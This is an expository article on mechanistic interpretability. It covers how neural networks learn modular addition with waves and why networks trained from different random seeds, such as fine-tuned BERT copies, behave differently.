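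They tested fully connected networks and transformers with one to four layers, including transformers with fixed and normal attention. They also varied the training settings and used both prime and composite moduli. To check their description, they fitted waves to the input of each unit, replaced the original inputs with the fitted waves, and ran the network again. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent over much of the range of settings. Separate waves in a and b were enough for the first layer of the transformers and every layer of the fully connected networks. Later layers of the transformers also needed waves in the sum a + b.

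The algorithm needs few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that, for a modulus of 59, five random frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. Nine are enough for a modulus of 5,900. In most of their networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The exception was a network with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings, which used every available frequency.

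### Whether the Clock exists

Several members of the same group then challenged the division into Clocks and Pizzas. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied four architectures with one hidden layer, all trained with modulus 59. Two were the transformers with fixed and normal attention, and two were fully connected networks, one of which added its input embeddings while the other placed them side by side. The main text describes 703 trained networks across the four architectures, but the appendix describes 703 of each. To compare different depths, they trained 100 seeds of each model.

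In the first layer, a typical unit receives one wave in a and another in b, each shifted by some amount. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that if the two shifts match in every unit, the units of one frequency together place the inputs on a disc, as in the Pizza. If the shifts are independent, the inputs lie on the surface of a doughnut. Both transformers and the network that added its embeddings formed discs, while the network that placed its embeddings side by side formed a doughnut. Because a disc is a flattened doughnut, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat all four architectures as using one class of shapes.

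They also compared where in the table each architecture's units responded most strongly, using a measure of distance that is zero for identical distributions. The two transformers were 0.02 apart, while the fully connected network that added its embeddings was about 0.10 from one and 0.12 from the other. They even found a disc in the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of a Clock. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

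This is strong evidence that the first layers are alike, but weaker evidence that the whole networks are. Zhong and colleagues had measured how much the final scores depended on the gap between a and b, and got very different results for the two kinds of attention. Networks can start from the same disc and still treat that gap differently later. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined later layers by counting the holes in the shapes they found there. But counting holes can't distinguish a thin ring from a thick one, and the ring's thickness is what changes when the gap affects the strength of the signal.

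### The level of description

Much of this disagreement is about how much detail an explanation needs. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for understanding a machine that processes information, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers how the hardware carries them out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation of a network has to match its intermediate steps, so producing the same outputs with a different algorithm is not enough.

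The findings on modular addition suggest that the algorithmic level has several levels of its own:

| Description | Networks it covers | What it leaves open about one network |
|---|---|---|
| It gives the right remainder for every sum. | Every network that has solved the task | Its whole method |
| It narrows down the answer with approximate cosets. | The fully connected networks and transformers of McCracken and colleagues | The shape of its first layer, its frequencies and its weights |
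| Its first layer places inputs on a disc. | Both kinds of transformer, and fully connected networks that add their embeddings | Its frequencies and weights |
| It uses circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44. | One fixed-attention network of Zhong and colleagues, and any other that happens to match | Which units carry each frequency |

Each row of the table covers a wider class of networks than the row below it and gives less detail about any one network. Whether two networks share a mechanism therefore depends on which differences we count. For example, two networks that use different frequencies have the same algorithm by the second row's description but different algorithms by the last row's.

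The top row is true of every successful network because researchers chose the networks for their success. A claim of universality could be weakened towards that row until no result could count against it. The claim about approximate cosets could still have failed. Replacing units with fitted waves might have ruined the networks' accuracy, or the number of frequencies might have grown in proportion to the modulus. The number did grow in proportion in the network without learned embeddings, so the claim that a logarithmic number of frequencies is enough covers a narrower class of networks than the claim about cosets.

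Whether two networks seem to share an algorithm can also depend on the choice of coordinates. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found that networks used nearly every frequency, which suggested a method unlike the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to measuring frequencies with the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 equals a power of 3. For example, 3 × 6 becomes 3¹ × 3³ = 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 4. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents modulo 6. Ordering the numbers by exponent leaves only a few frequencies and reveals that a transformer trained on multiplication adds the exponents on a circle.

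The class includes at least one other type of model. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a diffusion model that receives its numbers as pictures and draws the answer. When each number had only one picture, this model also represented the inputs as waves and combined them with trigonometric identities.

### Why training finds waves

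The results so far show that networks share an algorithm and why it gives right answers. But a table of memorized sums also gives right answers on the training data. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that waves being able to do modular addition does not imply that training must discover them.

Wang and colleagues derive the waves from the training data for a network with two layers of weights. Suppose we fix a and make a table that marks the right answer for each b. Increasing a by one shifts every mark by one place, so the tables for all values of a have the same eigenvectors. These eigenvectors are waves, as in the table of associations between the months. Early in training, while the weights are small, each frequency within a unit therefore grows or shrinks independently of the others.

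A unit has one set of weights for a, one for b and one for the answer. If a frequency is equally strong in all three sets and its waves are suitably aligned, the equations of Wang and colleagues reduce to

ds/dt = Cs² − λs

where s is the strength of the frequency and C is a constant that depends on the data. The constant λ is the strength of the weight decay. A frequency grows only if s is greater than λ/C. If this threshold is 0.010, a frequency that starts at 0.011 grows and one that starts at 0.009 dies out.

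Frequencies above the threshold compete, because stronger ones grow disproportionately fast. Without weight decay, the solution is

s(t) = s₀ / (1 − Cs₀t)

Suppose one frequency in a unit starts 10 per cent stronger than another. By the time the first has grown a hundredfold, the second has grown only tenfold. The first is then 11 times as strong as the second, and the unit has one dominant wave.

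*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had already described this competition and compared it to a lottery. It shows that the winner also depends on how well the unit's input and output waves are aligned at the start, since misaligned waves grow slowly or shrink. But that paper expresses the weights as waves from the outset, whereas Wang and colleagues derive the waves from the structure of the data.

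Together these results come close to an irrelevance demonstration. Under the stated conditions, one wave comes to dominate each unit regardless of the starting weights, though the weights determine which wave it is. Those conditions are fairly narrow, since both groups analyze two-layer networks with small starting weights, and He and colleagues' main proofs also assume the full table of sums and an activation function that squares its input.

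He and his colleagues also trained a network of 512 units with ReLU and p = 23, and found that every unit had learned a single frequency. After training, they replaced ReLU with other functions. With the absolute value, the square, the fourth power or the exponential, the network still got every sum right. With x or x³, its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, roughly chance. The functions that worked all have a component that gives the same output for an input and its negative, while x and x³ do not. Most of ReLU's shape therefore doesn't affect the trained network's answers.

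The squared version of the network also shows how networks that share the algorithm can still produce different exact scores. He and colleagues prove that when its units are spread evenly over all frequencies and shifts, their errors mostly cancel but leave small peaks at 2a and 2b. When a = 5, b = 4 and p = 7, the scores are proportional to 2.5 for the right answer, 0.75 for 3 and 1 (2a and 2b mod 7), and −1 for everything else. The cosine formula with all three frequencies gives every wrong answer the same score.

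The amount of weight decay affects whether a network belongs to the class. Wang and colleagues trained networks on 80 per cent of the table, with random labels for a tenth of the training sums. Without weight decay, the network fitted even the random labels and got none of the test sums right. With a little weight decay, it still fitted the random labels but got nearly all the test sums right. With five times that amount, it ignored the random labels and still solved the test sums. With ten times that amount, it could not learn at all.

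In these experiments, most units shrank almost to nothing, and the few that grew had one dominant frequency. This looks like selection among units, but training also changes the surviving units as they grow, whereas the reading test at the door only sorts. Competition between frequencies within each surviving unit makes one of them dominant.

*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a unit does not have to end up with a single frequency. It considers a network with one ReLU unit and no weight decay. If the unit initially responds only to the sum 0 + 0 and pushes the network away from the right answer, training turns the unit off, and it never changes again. Its weights have a spike at 0, which contains every frequency in equal amounts, so with p = 7 each of the three frequencies has a third of the total. Such starting weights are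 not typical, but they have a probability above zero.

Memana's result refutes the general claim that training always drives a unit to one frequency. It does not refute the narrower claim that this happens to units that remain active in a network large enough to solve the task. It also does not show that useful networks can work without waves, because a single unit cannot learn the whole table.

No comparable derivation exists for transformers and deeper networks. McCracken and colleagues found that adding learned embeddings or a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies a network uses from all of them to a handful, and they say they do not know why. Their bound explains why a handful is enough, but not why training stops there, especially since using every frequency would give the right answer a larger lead. The existing explanation of how training reaches the shared algorithm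 therefore covers a much narrower class of networks than the class that uses it.

### Which frequencies a run uses

The network of He and colleagues used all 11 frequencies available with p = 23, so we only need to explain why individual units used one frequency rather than another. To explain why a unit settled on frequency 4, we would look at its starting weights, where frequency 4 must have had a good combination of strength and alignment.

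In a network with learned embeddings, the question does arise for the whole network. Zhong and colleagues suggested that the frequencies 3, 17 and 44 in one of their networks also won a lottery at the start of training. This is plausible, but the equations for separate units do not establish it, because the units share embeddings and can affect one another through them.

Across many runs, every frequency is equally likely to appear in a trained network if the starting weights are independent random numbers from one distribution and the training sums are a random sample of the table. With p = 7, suppose we relabel every number by multiplying it by 3 and keeping the remainder. Then 5 + 4 = 2 becomes 1 + 5 = 6, which is also correct. Relabeling leaves the task unchanged but turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another. It also leaves the probability of every starting point unchanged,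 so the two frequencies are equally likely to be learned. The argument works for any prime modulus, because multiplication can turn any frequency into any other.

With a modulus of 66, multiplication can turn frequency 1 into frequency 5 but not into frequency 11, because 11 divides 66, while 1 and 5 share no factor with 66 other than 1. The symmetry therefore no longer guarantees that all frequencies are equally likely, and McCracken and colleagues found that all their architectures favored frequencies that produce exact cosets. That preference calls for an explanation of the whole class of networks trained with modulus 66. With modulus 59, nothing about the task favors frequency 17 over 18, so the explanation for one network's use of 17 has to come from the history of its training run.

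## Why networks trained the same way can behave differently

A network that adds with frequency 17 gives the same answers as one that adds with frequency 18. In other tasks, random differences in training can change what a network does. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model already trained on general text, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower task. All the copies started with the same BERT weights and trained on the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small final layer that turns BERT's output into a judgement.

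The copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent when judging new sentence pairs of the kind they had trained on, and any two copies gave the same answer to about 93 per cent of the pairs.

McCoy and colleagues then gave the copies a second test, designed to detect networks that use shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made up only of its words. But "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, where the subject and object swap places, the copies scored between 0 and 66 per cent, with an average of 19. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

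No copy got more than 4 per cent right on another kind of pair, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor" and "The student stopped the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. That shared failure raises a question about the whole class. The scores on swapped sentences raise the single-case question of why one copy scored 66 per cent when another with the same architecture and data scored 0.

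### What two networks share

Of these two copies, A scored 66 per cent and B scored 0. An explanation of A's score that cited only what the copies share would give us just as much reason to expect 66 per cent from B. Something that differs between the copies must therefore explain the difference in their scores.

An answer to a class question, however complete, leaves the difference between A and B unexplained. A common-feature explanation cites what A and B share. An irrelevance demonstration shows that the differences between systems do not affect a behavior, so it cannot apply when those differences make A and B behave differently. A selection explanation could explain why someone's collection contains A and not B, but not how A came to score higher.

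Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a good example of an explanation that covers a whole class of networks. He argues that networks flexible enough to fit almost any data still do well on new examples because they have a soft preference for simple solutions, which does not rule out complicated ones. He supports this with a mathematical bound that depends on how far we can compress a trained network. If a network trained on 400,000 examples can be stored in 10,000 bits, then with 99 per cent confidence, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most about 9 percentage points above its error rate on the training examples.

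Two copies that fit the training examples equally well and compress equally well have the same bound. This kind of bound might help explain why all 100 copies did well on ordinary sentence pairs. It cannot explain why A beat B on swapped sentences, and it doesn't cover that test, because the swapped sentences are a different kind from the training examples.

If two training runs produce different networks, some difference in their inputs or arithmetic caused it, though it may be too small or complicated for anyone to trace. A computer calculates its "random" numbers from the seed, so repeating every operation exactly produces the same network. Training is unlike radioactive decay in this respect, since one of two identical uranium nuclei can decay while the other does not, and that difference may have no explanation.

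The shared factors still matter. If the training examples had included many swapped sentences, both copies would probably have learned to handle them, and the order of the examples would have mattered much less. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that a network like BERT is equally likely to settle in, so small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. This would explain why scores vary across the 100 copies, but not why A scored higher than B.

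### Abilities that appear in only some runs

Sometimes two networks have different test scores only because the test is short. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was 0.21, so most of the apparent variation came from which sentences the test included. For the larger model the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation came from real differences between the trained networks.

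The loss of a language model usually varies little between seeds. Using five runs per setting of a model with 300 million weights, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed. If the variances from the two sources added up, changing both should have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Either change alone may be enough to make a run diverge from the others, in which case we cannot assign each a share of the variation, but five runs are too few to be sure.

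Networks that do equally well in training can still differ in what they can do. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to sort strings of parentheses into two groups. Checking for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses gave the right answer for every training string, and so did checking for proper nesting. The string "())(" passes only the first check, because it has two of each parenthesis but the second closing one has no earlier opening one to match.

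All 270 networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar strings. On strings where the two rules gave different answers, the networks' behavior fell into clusters, most of which were close to one rule or the other. Networks with a single layer never learned the nesting rule, so their depth explains why they lacked it. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the training settings and the random seed.

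Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied abilities that seem to appear suddenly as networks grow. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each size. The smallest networks all failed. At intermediate sizes, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, although a graph with only one run per size could jump from failure to success.

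They found a similar split in a larger model, Qwen2.5, after resetting its last layers to random weights and training it further. In one experiment, multiple-choice questions made up a tenth of the new training data. In the version with half a billion weights, some of the 80 runs scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. In the version with 1.5 billion weights, all the runs scored around 25 per cent or higher. The experiment only imitates training from scratch, since most of the starting weights came from one original run.

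### An average that describes no run

Zhao and colleagues also trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A network could learn to move the *first* auxiliary verb to the front or to move the *main* one. Both rules fitted the training questions, but they give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The main-verb rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the first-verb rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" A network scores 100 per cent on such sentences if it always follows the main-verb rule and 0 if it always follows the first-verb rule.

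In one experiment with 80 seeds, the scores clustered near 0 and near 100, and their mean was 68.8 per cent. We would get that mean if 55 networks scored 100 and 25 scored 0:

(55 × 100 + 25 × 0) / 80 = 68.75

The next run in such a group has about a 69 per cent chance of following the main-verb rule. Predicting a score of 69 per cent for that run would be wrong by either 31 or 69 points, because no network in the group scores near 69 per cent.

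In another experiment, the scores of three-layer networks centered on about 70 per cent and few networks reached 100, so 70 is a sensible prediction for a new run. The group of 80 has almost the same average, but the two averages need different explanations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the three-layer networks are too small to learn either rule properly, which would explain their middling scores. No network in the group of 80 has a middling score, and that group's average reflects how often training leads to each rule.

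A change in the average can mislead in the same way. If a new mixture of training data raised the mean of the 80 networks from 68.75 to 80 per cent, every network could have improved modestly, or nine could have switched rules while the other 71 stayed the same.

### Tracing a difference to its source

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability partly by its search for causal explanations of the model itself. To explain why one network differs from another, researchers need to find where inside the networks and when during training the two diverge. Yang and Park (2026) took most of the steps this requires in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*.

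Yang and Park trained 278 small transformers, which differed only in their random seeds, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The networks received each city as a code, without its coordinates. Their final losses all fell within a 5 per cent band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On tests that mixed the two regions, the networks' accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent.

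The difference could have arisen in the original training or in the fine-tuning. To find out which, researchers fine-tuned 43 of the networks ten times each with different seeds. The seed of the original training accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in the results, so the difference probably arose mainly before fine-tuning.

The original seed set both the starting weights and the order of the data. Yang and Park separated them by taking ten runs and training a new network for each of the 90 other combinations of their weights and orders. How well a run had originally done predicted neither how its weights would do with other orders nor how its order would do with other weights. An invented example with two of each shows how this can happen:

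| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting weights 1** | 40% | 10% |
| **Starting weights 2** | 10% | 40% |

Each set of weights averages 25 per cent accuracy, and so does each order, so neither set of weights and neither order is better on average. But switching from weights 1 to weights 2 lowers accuracy from 40 to 10 per cent with order 1 and raises it from 10 to 40 per cent with order 2. Whether weights 1 help or hurt depends on the order, so an explanation of the top-left network has to mention both its weights and its order.

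Comparing saved versions of the networks, or *checkpoints*, can narrow down when a difference arose. For 266 of the runs, Yang and Park fine-tuned the checkpoint at which the loss first reached about 0.96. Accuracy still ranged from 8 to 45 per cent, although the checkpoints had nearly equal losses. The results correlated at 0.84 with those from the fully trained networks, so most of the difference was already present at that point.

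Researchers can also check whether two runs ended in separate low-loss regions. They mix the two networks' weights in varying proportions and measure the loss of each mixture. If the loss rises between the two networks, a *barrier* separates them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, applied this method to the 100 copies of BERT. They found little or no barrier between two copies that both did well on the shortcut test, or between two that both did badly, but barriers separated the good copies from the bad ones. They measured these barriers only on ordinary sentence pairs, so the barriers could predict how a copy would handle unfamiliar sentences.

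Two networks can behave the same even when a loss barrier separates them. In the two-weight network that has to double its input, a = b = 1.41 and a = b = −1.41 both give the right output, but halfway between them both weights are zero, so the output is 0 and the loss rises to 4. The evidence from BERT is stronger because networks in different regions also behaved differently. Still, knowing which region a run ended in does not explain why it ended there.

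Juneja and colleagues followed training checkpoints on a paraphrase task. Some runs near the edge of the poorly performing group moved towards the other group as training continued, but those near its center became more separated from it. Longer training would probably not have moved these central runs into the other group.

A network's internal features can predict its behavior without causing it. Li and colleagues found that networks with certain attention patterns usually followed the nesting rule. But when they disabled the parts responsible for these patterns, they saw that some of those parts had been making the networks less likely to follow the rule. To find out what a component does, researchers have to alter it and see how the network's behavior changes.

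Yang and Park suspected that the difference came from how the fifth of their networks' six layers represented the cities. They used one of the best networks as a teacher and two poor ones as recipients. They trained the recipients further on ordinary statements about cities, with a penalty that pulled their fifth-layer activations towards the teacher's, and kept the penalty during fine-tuning. The recipients' accuracy on mixed regions rose to 28 and 27 per cent. When the penalty instead pulled each recipient towards its own earlier activations, accuracy stayed below about 20 per cent, which Yang and Park count as no real success. Training a recipient to imitate the teacher's outputs brought its outputs closer to the teacher's but left accuracy at about 7 per cent.

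This is good evidence that the representation, rather than something visible in the outputs, caused much of the difference. Yang and Park then repeated the transfer with 274 teachers and a single recipient, and better teachers generally produced better results. But the best networks scored at least 40 per cent, so copying one layer closed only part of the gap. They also do not know which property of the representation matters, or how a particular combination of weights and data order produced it.

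They also tested the method on two of the smaller Pythia language models, each available in ten versions trained from different seeds. Each model learned which cities invented people lived in and which country each city was in. It then had to name the countries of people for whom it had never seen the two facts combined. The worst of the ten models with 160 million weights got 22 per cent right. This rose to 40 per cent with a strong model's representation from a late layer, and to 26 per cent in a control where the model was only held close to its own representation. Representations from an early layer gave no improvement over this control.

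### What a class result adds for a single model

Someone who relies on one deployed model can rarely retrain it from hundreds of seeds, but can still use results about its class as a default expectation. Judging from earlier copies, a newly fine-tuned copy of BERT will very probably score about 84 per cent on ordinary sentence pairs and fail on passive ones. Scores on swapped sentences varied widely among the earlier copies, so anyone who needs to know how the new copy handles them will have to test it.

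*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Early in training, the models quickly became more alike, then they diverged. Later the larger models slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more on frequent tokens and function words, such as "the", than on rare tokens and content words. A large model's behavior on common function words is therefore easier to predict from other seeds than a small model's behavior on rare content words.

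An investigator can also use a class result to decide which details to ignore. If the starting weights barely affect the loss, they can explain little about a model's ordinary loss. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar reason to put less weight on data order in some cases. Models that received the same data in different orders at first wrote in ways that a classifier could tell apart, but these differences faded over training on up to a trillion tokens. These findings apply only to the behavior that the researchers studied. Data order and the final layer's starting weights hardly affected BERT's ordinary score, yet they were the only deliberate differences between copies that scored 0 and 66 per cent on swapped sentences.

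Finally, the usual pattern gives researchers a baseline for spotting unusual models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a tension between wanting results to be universal and noticing real differences between seeds. Knowing how much runs normally vary makes this tension easier to manage. If losses have a standard deviation of 0.008 across runs, a loss 0.05 above the mean is about six standard deviations out and needs investigating. On swapped sentences, the standard deviation across copies of BERT was 17 percentage points, so a copy that scored 17 points above the mean would be unremarkable.

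*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracks which kinds of text contribute most and least to a Pythia model's training at each stage. The broad pattern was the same across ordinary seeds, including runs where only the starting weights or only the data order changed. Seed 3 of the 410-million-weight model followed a very different pattern, which the paper attributes to a training failure. Nobody could have known this pattern was unusual without the other runs, but those runs cannot explain why seed 3's training failed, because they had the same architecture and data and trained normally.
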